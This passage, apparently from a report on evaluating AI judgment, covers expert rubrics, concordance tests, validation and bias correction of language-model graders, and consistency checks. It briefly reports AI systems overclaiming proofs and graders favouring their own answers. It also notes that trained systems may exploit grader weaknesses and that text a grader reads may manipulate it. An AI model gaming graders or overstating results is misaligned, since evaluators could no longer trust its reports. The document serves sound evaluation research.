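Once the list exists, experts apply it fairly consistently. Two of them separately judged whether responses met the criteria, and their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement now arises earlier, when an expert writes the list and sets the weights. Another shopkeeper might give regular customers a weight of 1 and profit a weight of 3. A tester can measure how much the weights matter by scoring the same responses with several experts' weights, or with equal weights, and checking whether the ranking changes.

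*MoReBench* tested its rubrics on 30 dilemmas. Experts wrote deliberately weak, medium and strong reasoning, and the scores differed significantly between the levels. Other experts then wrote strong arguments for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of strong arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, so the rubrics showed no clear bias toward either conclusion, though thirty cases are too few to rule out a small one.

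The researchers then used a model grader to apply the rubrics to the reasoning that 14 AI models wrote before answering, or to a summary of it where the company hides the original. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about logical reasoning, such as justifying a trade-off between conflicting duties. The two sets of criteria aren't equally difficult, because a response can avoid harmful advice by recommending very little. In a separate set of 150 cases, the models had to reason within a given ethical theory. They scored about 65% with Kantian duties and utilitarianism, and 57% to 58% with virtue ethics and contractarianism.

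Longer responses have more chances to meet a criterion. In several model families, smaller models scored higher than larger ones, possibly because the smaller models wrote out more of their reasoning. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a length-adjusted score, which divides the average score by the average length in thousands of characters. With this adjustment, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families. The adjustment is crude, however. A model that scores 60 with 2,000 characters drops to 30, below one that scores 40 with 1,000 characters, even if the longer reasoning is worth reading.

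*MoReBench* scores also had no clear relation to popularity. The paper compared them with scores from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and with results on tests of maths, coding and general knowledge. All the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.22. With 14 models, even a moderately strong relationship could go undetected. But there is no reason to assume that the answer most people like is the one experts would consider best reasoned. Public votes measure preference, which is more useful for choosing a chatbot's tone of voice than for choosing a medical adviser.

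DeepResearch Bench II, a test of long research reports, takes its criteria from survey articles that experts have already published, so experts don't have to write the criteria from scratch. According to *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026), software extracts facts and inferences from the articles, people clean up the list, and specialists revise it. The system being tested isn't allowed to use some of these articles, so it has to reconstruct their content from other sources.

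This makes an open question easier to mark, but it measures how much of the experts' account a system can recover. A system that finds a better framing may get no credit for it. Jing also imagines a historical report in which every citation is real and every required point is present, but the main causal claim only repeats an earlier historian's. Such a report could pass every check without showing any judgment. Jing cites another benchmark, ReportLogic, for evidence that headings, summaries and labels such as "evidence" can make a report look better organised without adding support for its claims.

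### Concordance tests

A concordance test gives the system and a panel of experts the same small decisions, and scores each of the system's answers by how many experts chose it. It suits decisions under uncertainty where the options are clear but experts differ about how much a piece of evidence should count. It can't test whether the system would have thought of the options itself.

Medical schools use a version called the script concordance test. Each item describes a case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new fact and asks how it changes the picture. For example, a shopkeeper who is thinking of charging £12 for an umbrella might be told that the supermarket down the road has sold out. The shopkeeper would then rate whether this makes £12 a much worse idea (−2), a worse one (−1), neither better nor worse (0), a better one (+1) or a much better one (+2).

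Under the usual scoring rule, the most popular answer earns one point. Any other answer $k$ earns the number of experts who chose it, $n_k$, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer:

$$\text{credit}(k) = \frac{n_k}{\max_m n_m}$$

If ten shopkeepers answer the question, the credit might look like this.

| Answer | Shopkeepers who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.2 |
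| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| +1 | 5 | 1.0 |
| +2 | 3 | 0.6 |

The shopkeeper who answered −1 may have worried that the shop would seem to be exploiting a shortage. That answer gets some credit here, although an ordinary answer key would mark it wrong.

The panel members' average credit on their own test is 0.72 in this example, which is too high because each person's own vote helped set the scale. If the tester scores each shopkeeper against the other nine, the average falls to 0.62. A system that always picks the most popular answer scores 1.0 and seems to beat the experts, although it has only learned which answer is most common among them.

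The largest study to use this method on language models was published by McCoy and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2025. PCMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that the study used 750 questions from ten international datasets covering several medical specialties. Pittman writes in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* that the models did better than medical students but worse than residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) and attending physicians (fully trained specialists).

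AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the result to overconfidence. In the umbrella example, an overconfident system might answer +2 when the panel's most popular answer was +1, and lose 0.4 of a point. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* adds that models gave too much weight to trivial details and failed to change their conclusions when the patient's information changed. Some tuning meant to make the models more helpful had made their overconfidence worse.

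A concordance test measures only how closely a system agrees with the panel. If most of the panel share an outdated belief, a system that gives the up-to-date answer will lose marks. Tests scored against a confirmed diagnosis avoid this problem, and AI does better than physicians on some of them. The medical reference service epocrates reports that in a *Science* study, OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians on difficult diagnostic tasks. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of 143 published cases.

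These results can both be right, because naming the disease from a full case report is a different skill from deciding how much one new fact should change a doctor's mind. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study of 21 models that fits this explanation. The models were getting better at diagnosis from comprehensive information, but still did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses when information was missing.

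### Measuring disagreement

If experts often disagree, a single expert's verdict says little about a system. Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement by coding each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts $H_1$ and $H_2$, the agreement is

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1-|H_1-H_2|\,\big]$$

On average, graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two graders choosing at random, with no ties. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses also disagreed with the original grades. In about 23% of their ratings, they judged the model's work better than the human's.

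Graders sometimes disagree because they are careless and sometimes because they value different things. A tester can distinguish the two by giving each grader the same pair of responses again a few weeks later. If graders often reverse their own verdicts, the task is unclear or they are rushing. If each grader is consistent but they disagree with one another, the tester should report the split, because an average would hide it.

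How much experts disagree with each other also gives a standard for judging the system. *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* had 12 physicians answer ethical questions without knowing which model had written them, so their agreement with each other could be compared with their agreement with the models. A model that agreed with physicians 60% of the time would be doing poorly if the physicians agreed with each other 90% of the time, but its result would be ordinary if they agreed 60% of the time.

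Evaluators can learn more by comparing the system with individual experts as well as with their average. *Large language models approach expert-level clinical knowledge and reasoning in ophthalmology* reports a mock exam in which GPT-4 scored 69%. The expert eye doctors scored between 64% and 90%, with a median of 76%, so GPT-4 did worse than the median expert but better than the lowest-scoring one. The exam had an answer key, but the same comparison works for judgment if graders mark each expert's work and the system's without knowing whose is whose.

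GDPval lacks this comparison because graders saw only one human product for each task. An expert whose work loses to that product half the time is doing as well as the professional who made it. Adding a second professional's work to the blind comparison would show how often a competent person wins. METR's review of accepted human patches similarly showed that even good code often fails a second review.

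### When experts miss mistakes

Averaging more verdicts reduces random error but doesn't correct mistakes that most of the experts make. A tester can find those mistakes by hiding items with known answers among the rest. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) did this with research reports written by AI.

The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists who had each published peer-reviewed research in the relevant field. The specialists chose the research questions, then judged whether the scientific literature supported each of 40 claims per report. A quarter of all the items had known answers. Most of these were real sentences that the researchers had altered to introduce an error, such as reversing cause and effect or attributing a finding to the wrong paper.

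Working alone, the specialists got 87 of these 143 hidden items right (60.8%). The researchers then ran three rounds of audit, each with a stronger AI agent checking the same claims. When the agent disagreed with the current verdict, it had to submit evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first round, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

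Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account by members of the team, attributes the improvement to the change in task. An auditor only has to compare two arguments that someone has already made, while an expert starting from a blank page has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict. The three rounds of auditing together took only 34.5% of the experts' total time, partly because each round left fewer disputes.

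After seeing the agent's evidence in the first round, the specialists corrected 80% of their wrong answers when the agent was right, but abandoned 17% of their correct answers when it was wrong. In 11% of all cases, both were wrong and the error remained. Audits that start from a disagreement can't catch these shared errors, so a tester should also audit a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

Of the 143 hidden items, 120 contained a planted error, so someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have reached 84% accuracy. The first result therefore mostly shows that specialists overlook planted errors. Huang and colleagues also had no comparison group that reviewed the reports a second time without an AI agent, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

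Many judgments have no correct answer, unlike the claims in *DeepFact*, but the method still applies to the factual part of a judgment. A shopkeeper who has approved a price of £12 could read the strongest argument against it, including any invoice the agent misread, and then decide again. The tester should keep both verdicts, because the shopkeeper might have been swayed by better evidence or by more persuasive wording.

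### Grading by people who have studied the same question

Even a qualified grader may lack the time or background to judge a long piece of work well. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested its own reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees consider the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are compatible. If each committee accepts 24 papers out of 100 and only 12 are on both lists, each accepts 12 papers that the other rejects, so they disagree about 24.

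A developer can exploit this randomness by submitting many weak papers and announcing only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central question from a research paper that was not yet public, gave it to an AI agent, and asked researchers who wrote the paper to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

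They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and further credit for experiments. It could use the web and get feedback from AI reviewers.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had handled the engineering, including hundreds of hours of computing on specialised chips, and their first ideas resembled the authors'. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work, which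 its reviewer called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and continued in the same direction. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But an AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers made many of the same criticisms, so bias is unlikely to explain them all. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same failures. They acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they published the reviews so others could check them.

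Two papers are still a very small sample. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators gave the agents a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that figure were right for each paper, both would fail 49% of the time, so the two rejections alone can't rule it out. The low scores and repeated failures are stronger evidence than the number of rejections. The study shows that the agents fell short of a top conference's standard, but it didn't give another human researcher the same six days, so it doesn't show how a person would have done under the same limits.

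The study's researchers also disagree about what went wrong. Some blame a lack of creativity, some blame poor judgment, and others think the agents became stuck on an early conclusion. Grades for a finished paper can't separate these explanations. A narrower test of judgment could give an agent several half-finished lines of research and ask the original authors to grade only its choice of which one to continue.

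## Checking whether a language model can do the grading

Expert grading is slow, and grading one AI system in GDPval took the equivalent of about a year of full-time work for one person. Testers therefore often use a model grader, a language model that marks another system's responses. It reads the task, the response and instructions, such as a rubric or a request to pick the better of two responses, and returns a verdict within seconds. Developers also use these verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning.

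### Validating a grader

A tester who wants a model to mark the shop agent's pricing memos as good or bad first needs a sample that people have marked. Experienced shopkeepers could mark 200 memos without seeing the model's verdicts, and then the model would mark the same memos. The sample should include plenty of both good and bad memos, and some from every system under test.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
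|---|---|---|
| 100 memos the shopkeepers call good | 90 | 10 |
| 100 memos the shopkeepers call bad | 30 | 70 |

The grader agrees with the shopkeepers on 160 memos out of 200, or 80%. Some of that agreement is luck, so testers often report Cohen's kappa, which rescales the observed agreement $p_o$ by the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here agreement by chance would be 50%, so kappa is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. If 90% of the memos had been good, a grader that passed every memo would have agreed with the shopkeepers 90% of the time but had a kappa of zero.

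Testers judge how often the model agrees with the shopkeepers against how often the shopkeepers agree with each other, as they would for any system they compare with experts. If they compare the model with a panel's majority verdict, they must compare individual shopkeepers with a majority verdict too, because it is less noisy than one person's.

A single agreement figure doesn't show how many of the errors are false passes and how many are false fails. This grader wrongly fails 10% of good memos and wrongly passes 30% of bad ones. If the owner will act on every memo that passes, the false passes matter more.

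The next check is repeatability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had graders mark the same responses five times and counted how often the verdicts matched. They also gave the graders strict, neutral and lenient instructions. A verdict that changes with the instructions is borderline, and a grader with many such verdicts has no firm standard.

The tester should show the grader each pair of responses in both orders, because some graders favour whichever response comes first. To test for length bias, the tester can pad a memo with sentences that add nothing and see whether the grader gives it a higher mark.

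These checks need repeating from time to time because the company behind the grader may update it, and new systems may make mistakes that the old sample didn't contain. A system trained on the grader's verdicts may also learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses, so people need to mark some of that system's new work.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

If the tester knows a grader's error rates, a formula from medical testing can correct its score. Let $\theta$ be the true share of good responses, $q_1$ the chance that the grader passes a good response, and $f$ the chance that it passes a bad one. The share it passes is

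$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta) f$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{q_1 - f}$$

Suppose the grader passes 70% of 1,000 new memos. With the error rates in the table, the true share of good memos is (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or about 67%. About 667 good memos produce 600 passes and 333 bad ones produce another 100, for a total of 700.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with the same error rates, the raw score is too high when fewer than 75% of responses are good and too low when more are. This makes systems look more alike than they are. A system with 20% good responses would score 42%, and one with 95% would score 87%.

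The precision of the corrected score also depends on how precisely the tester knows the error rates. With 100 good and 100 bad memos in the human-marked sample, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points around the 67%, even if the grader marks an unlimited number of new memos. The tester can then reduce the margin only by having people mark more memos.

### When error rates differ between systems

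Comparing two systems is riskier because the grader's error rates may differ between them. Suppose 60% of agent A's memos are good and 55% of agent B's are. The grader passes 90% of good memos from either agent, but B's bad memos are more persuasive, so it passes 50% of those and only 30% of A's. Overall, it passes 66% of A's memos and 72% of B's. If the tester measures the error rates only on A's memos and uses them to correct both scores, the results are 60% for A and 70% for B. The correction therefore widens the worse agent's lead from 6 points to 10.

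The correction widened the false gap because it divides by $q_1 - f$, which is 0.60 here. The divisor is much smaller for a grader that barely distinguishes good from bad, so any mismatch in the error rates has a larger effect on the corrected gap.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, using questions with known answers to check the graders' verdicts. With Mistral Large as the grader, the divisor for biology was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Applying the grader's error rates on one model's answers to both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. The estimates were more reliable in maths, where the grader was more accurate and its error rates differed less between models.

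The remedy is to measure the grader's error rates separately for each system, which takes some of the human time the grader was meant to save. The corrected result may still be too imprecise. In a case study in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction moved the result in the right direction, but the margin of error was too wide for it to replace side-by-side human ratings of the two systems. When two systems are close in quality, it may be simpler to have people compare them directly.

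### Grading questions the grader can't answer

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested whether graders could recognise a correct answer to a hard question. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, across maths, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, and kept the questions for which it produced both right and wrong answers. This gave 350 pairs of similarly styled answers, one right and one wrong. A grader saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a mistake.

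GPT-4o scored 57% with the better of two sets of instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 81%. A grader that guessed separately for each order would be right both times in only 25% of pairs, so Tan and colleagues are a little harsh in describing GPT-4o's result as only slightly better than guessing.

The models' ability to grade closely tracked their ability to answer. GPT-4o solved 55% of the questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65%. But in coding, Claude solved 88% of the problems and judged only 64% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o was better at judging maths answers than at solving maths problems.

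These scores are out of date, since o3-mini is from early 2025. If models still improve at grading as they improve at solving problems, current models should do much better on such questions. But that wouldn't show how well they grade work with no right answer.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, looked more closely at the link between answering questions and grading answers. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with model answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six AI models answered all the questions, and three people marked each response. The researchers then compared these marks with the verdicts of model graders, which were given either no reference answer, their own answer or one written by a human. GPT-4o's agreement with the human marks in pairwise comparisons, measured by kappa, was as follows.

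| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o agreed with people much less when grading questions it couldn't answer than when grading those it could. Giving it its own wrong answer as a reference reduced agreement further, while giving it a correct one largely fixed the problem. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could grade better with human-written references than GPT-4o could without them.

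References need checking too. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references in the older benchmark were wrong or badly reasoned. When they introduced errors into correct references, graders using those references agreed with people less than graders with no reference. Model-written references that people had checked worked almost as well as human-written ones, so experts may not need to write every reference from scratch.

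The graders also wrongly passed their own responses more often than those of other models. A human-written reference reduced this bias but did not remove it.

These models date from 2024, and stronger ones can answer more of the questions. But testers most want help with tasks at the edge of what current models can do, and the same weakness is likely to reappear there. For tasks that call for judgment, a correct reference answer can cover only the factual parts, such as what an umbrella cost the shop.

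### Accurate graders and useful rewards

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a more accurate grader trains a better model. They trained two small models to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions, with other models grading the answers against rubrics. In one version, the grader marked each criterion as met or not met, and in the other it gave a rating from 0 to 10.

When the grader was GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than yes-or-no verdicts in all four training set-ups, yet training with ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because, in this kind of training, the model learns nothing from a question when all its attempts get the same mark, and ratings separated attempts that had received the same yes-or-no verdict.

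Most of the gains were under 2 points on a 100-point scale, and with a weaker grader, ratings won only three of eight comparisons. Models did all the marking. Three stronger models voted on which verdicts were correct, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the trained models. GPT-OSS-120B comes from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B and may favor the same kinds of answers. The experiment shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful a training signal is, but people might not have preferred the resulting answers.

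Asking a grader to check all the criteria at once is cheaper than asking about each one separately, but it reduced accuracy in seven of eight set-ups. It also made the smaller grader more lenient.

### Graders that run checks

An ordinary model grader has only the information the tester gives it. If the shop agent writes in its memo that umbrellas cost £5 each, the grader can judge whether that is plausible but can't look at the invoice. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) describes graders that can look for evidence themselves. Such a grader decides what to check, carries out the check, records the result and either continues or gives a verdict. It might run a piece of code, search for a drug's current dosage, or inspect the files that another agent claims to have changed. The survey's definition requires at least one step that gathers evidence, tests a specific point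 or reconsiders a verdict in light of another check, so a group of models that only vote doesn't qualify.

A grader that runs checks can fail in new ways. It may check the wrong claim, find weak evidence or misread a result, and its verdict will still look well supported. A web page or file it reads may also contain text that manipulates the grader.

You et al. found that graders that ran checks had no consistent advantage on existing tests. On JudgeBench, the best grader that ran checks scored 66.7%, and the best that didn't scored 67.7%. On RM-Bench, one check-running grader led by about 10 points while the others trailed. All these graders used small models, and the tests consist of fixed pairs of responses, which can often be judged without outside evidence. A fairer test would include memos that read well but contradict the invoices.

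*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used graders of this kind on a collection of 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, for which no answer key could exist. Seven AI systems each had up to 12 hours per problem, and four models then reviewed every attempt separately. Each reviewer listed what a solution had to establish, checked the assumptions and decisive steps, and could redo calculations, but was not allowed to fill gaps in the argument. It then classed the attempt as solved, partly solved or unsolved.

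The table shows how many of the 82 problems each reviewer judged solved.

| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Every reviewer ranked GPT-6 Astra first, which is good evidence that its attempts were the strongest. The number of problems it solved is much less certain. Fifteen of its solutions were accepted by at least one reviewer, but only eight were accepted by all four. The reviewers disagreed even more about whether systems had claimed more than they proved. One reviewer found such a claim in 30% of GLM-5.3 Flash's attempts, while another found one in 93%.

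All four reviewers were also contestants. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted more solutions from the two OpenAI systems than any other reviewer did, and fewer from each of the other five systems. It may favour work that resembles its own, or it may be the best of the four at mathematics, able to follow Astra's correct proofs and find errors in the weaker attempts, or both. The counts fit either explanation, and no independent experts reviewed the solutions. Li and colleagues recommend that experts check a sample without knowing which system wrote each solution, including attempts that the reviewers unanimously accepted or rejected.

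### Disagreement, shared mistakes and repeatability

Validation treats human verdicts as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disputes, and Krumdick and colleagues discarded the 14% of responses on which their markers reached no clear verdict. Those choices are reasonable for factual questions, but in evaluating judgment the disputed cases are often the most important.

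Suppose six of ten shopkeepers prefer £8 for the umbrella and four prefer £12. A grader that always chooses £8 agrees perfectly with the majority, but this doesn't make £12 a mistake. The error correction doesn't help, because it only estimates the share of responses the majority would approve. The tester can instead check whether the grader captures the disagreement, without deciding which price is right, by asking it to predict how the shopkeepers would split and comparing its prediction with the actual 6–4 vote.

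A grader may also make the same mistakes as the system it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. Each grader underrated models more accurate than itself.

Adding more graders helps only if their mistakes differ. If four graders each wrongly pass 30% of bad responses and their errors are independent, all four will pass a bad response less than 1% of the time, compared with 30% if they all make the same errors. In one *OpenProblemBench* attempt, Kimi K3 checked its calculation with a second program, but both programs contained the same incorrect convention. A mathematical identity that didn't rely on the convention exposed the error.

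Supporters of model graders can reply that people are unreliable too. GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, while fatigue doesn't affect how a model applies its instructions. A developer can also reduce the randomness in a model's output until it gives nearly the same verdict each time it grades the same work.

This reply is right that a repeatable grader is useful for spotting changes between versions of a system, though only if its error rates stay the same. But the 71% measures agreement between different people, so it should be compared with agreement between different models, and *OpenProblemBench*'s reviewers often disagreed. Zhang and colleagues measured how often models repeat their own verdicts but didn't ask people to mark the same work twice, so their study doesn't show that models are more repeatable than experts.

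Repeatability is also weak evidence of accuracy. A grader that passes every memo is perfectly repeatable, but running it again will not correct its mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, ratings were more repeatable than yes-or-no verdicts in seven of eight set-ups, including at least three of the four in which GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings.

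## Testing judgment by consistency when there is no reference answer

Suppose the shop's agent estimates a 70% chance that regular customers would resent a £12 umbrella and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that they wouldn't. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong, and a tester can tell this without knowing anything about the customers.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) build a general method on this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester finds a set of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the system's answers are related in that way. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't show which one. Passing the check proves much less, because a system can be consistently wrong.

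An inconsistent system can also judge very well. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human, on 200,000 positions without pawns, where turning or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. The program rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When the board was turned or mirrored, its rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Testers therefore need to measure both how often a system contradicts itself and by how much.

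### Repeating cases

One simple procedure is to give a judge several cases, each more than once. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argued that an expert must distinguish between different cases and treat similar ones alike. They combined the two requirements into a ratio, the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index:

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}} = \frac{\frac{r}{n-1}\sum_i (\bar{x}_i-\bar{x})^2}{\frac{1}{n(r-1)}\sum_i\sum_j (x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i)^2}$$

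The judge sees each of $n$ cases $r$ times. Its verdict on case $i$ the $j$-th time is $x_{ij}$, its average verdict on that case is $\bar{x}_i$, and the average of all verdicts is $\bar{x}$. For example, the agent might price umbrellas twice for each of four mornings, so $n = 4$ and $r = 2$.

| Morning | First price | Second price | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | £7 | £8 | £7.50 |
| Drizzle | £9 | £10 | £9.50 |
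| Steady rain | £10 | £11 | £10.50 |
| Storm | £10 | £11 | £10.50 |

The variance between mornings, multiplied by the number of repeats, is 4.0. The variance between repeats is 0.5, so the ratio is 8. An agent that picked prices at random would score around 1.

Suppose another agent ignores the weather and charges £1 for each letter in the name of the day: £6 on Monday, £7 on Tuesday, £9 on Wednesday and £8 on Thursday. It gives the same price every time it sees the same morning, so its inconsistency is zero and its ratio is infinite. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Criteria for performance evaluation* that an agent can score well on the index by consistently using an irrelevant feature. A tester can catch this by adding pairs of mornings that differ only in the day's name, where the price should stay the same, and pairs that differ only in the weather, where it should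 usually change.

Weiss and colleagues tested the index on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, seeing each problem twice, and twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from nine places. Participants' rankings by the index and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.46 in arithmetic and 0.68 in golf. With so few people, the true correlation in arithmetic could be from almost zero to about 0.75. Comparing each person with the group's average answer worked better, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89, but that method fails when most of the group makes the same mistake.

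The index did worse in a study of how people judge the risk of flying in bad weather. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, found that it was unrelated to flight experience and did not significantly separate qualified pilots from student pilots or geography students. Experienced pilots aren't necessarily better judges of risk, but one would expect them to judge it better than geography students do.

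These studies all tested people. With a language model, the tester should run each repeat in a new session, so that the model can't copy its earlier answer. Reducing the randomness in the model's output would also make the ratio very large without improving the model's judgment, so repeats are more informative if the tester changes the wording.

### Rewording, framing and order

A tester can keep the facts of a case the same and change how they are presented. The tester can reword the sentences without changing their meaning, or change the framing by emphasizing different facts, such as that 6 of the shop's 30 regulars will stop coming or that 24 will stay. The tester can also change the order of the options, listing £8 first in one version and £12 first in another.

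Fluri and colleagues measured how rewording affects the verdicts of a small language model trained to read the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case and predict whether there had been a violation. They had GPT-3.5 reword one fact in each of 500 cases and checked that the meaning had not changed. When they picked the fact at random, the verdict changed only in cases where the model had put the probability of a violation close to 50%. When they picked the fact to which the model had given the most weight, rewording reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts and 7% of its "violation" verdicts.

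The random choice shows how much ordinary variation in wording matters, while the deliberate one shows what someone could achieve by looking for a weakness. The lopsided result also suggests that new wording made this model more likely to find a violation.

Wording affected forecasts too. Fluri and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 104 questions about the future. GPT-4's highest and lowest answers differed by more than 20 percentage points on 12.5% of the questions, and GPT-3.5's did on 30.8%. They also asked identical questions four times each and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of these large gaps.

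To apply this to advice on a dilemma or a business strategy, a tester could take these steps:

1. Write several versions of each case, and have people confirm that they contain the same facts.
2. Run every version many times in separate sessions, to distinguish the effect of the wording from chance.
3. Ask how strongly the system prefers its choice. If it considers £8 and £12 almost equally good, a small change in wording can reverse the choice without revealing much of a mistake.
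4. Report the effect of each change as well as the average.

Suppose the agent recommends £12 in 70% of runs when that option comes first and in 40% when it comes second. Averaging the two rates gives 55% and removes the order effect from the score, just as averaging over both orders does for graders that favour the first response. But an owner who asks once will still get advice that depends on the order of the options.

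A change of verdict can be reasonable. "A supplier recommends £12" and "a regular customer recommends £12" describe the same price, but a sensible shopkeeper would treat them differently. People therefore need to check before the test that the versions are equivalent.

### Logical relations between answers

Other checks use different questions whose answers constrain each other. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forecasts on 380 questions, in 1,220 variants. They scored each violation of these constraints from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

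| What must hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event happens and doesn't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Different wordings of a question get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A running total never falls, and a record never gets worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row is Bayes' rule, which links the chance of $A$ if $B$ happens to the chance of $B$ if $A$ happens. GPT-4 appears to do much worse on this check than on the others, partly because of how it is scored. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the gap between the two sides of the rule, so a gap of 0.04 counts as a strong violation. For opposites, the total has to differ from 1 by 0.2.

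Similar checks work for decisions when one case is clearly stronger than another. Fluri and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They also made each record better or worse, for example by changing the number of previous crimes. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. Hardly anyone thinks another crime should help a suspect get bail, even if they disagree about who deserves it. In the shop, an agent that orders 20 umbrellas when it has 10 in stock should not order 30 when it has 15, if nothing else has changed.

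Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the approach to ten logical rules. They treated a system's probabilities as prices for bets and measured every violation on one scale, the profit an opponent could guarantee. If the agent gives a 50% chance of selling out of umbrellas and a 60% chance of not selling out, it should pay 50p and 60p for two tickets that each pay £1 if right. An opponent who sells it both tickets collects £1.10 and pays out £1 whatever happens, a guaranteed profit of 10p.

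The actual measure assumes a market whose prices adjust as people bet. For an event with probability $p$ and its opposite with probability $q$, the guaranteed profit is

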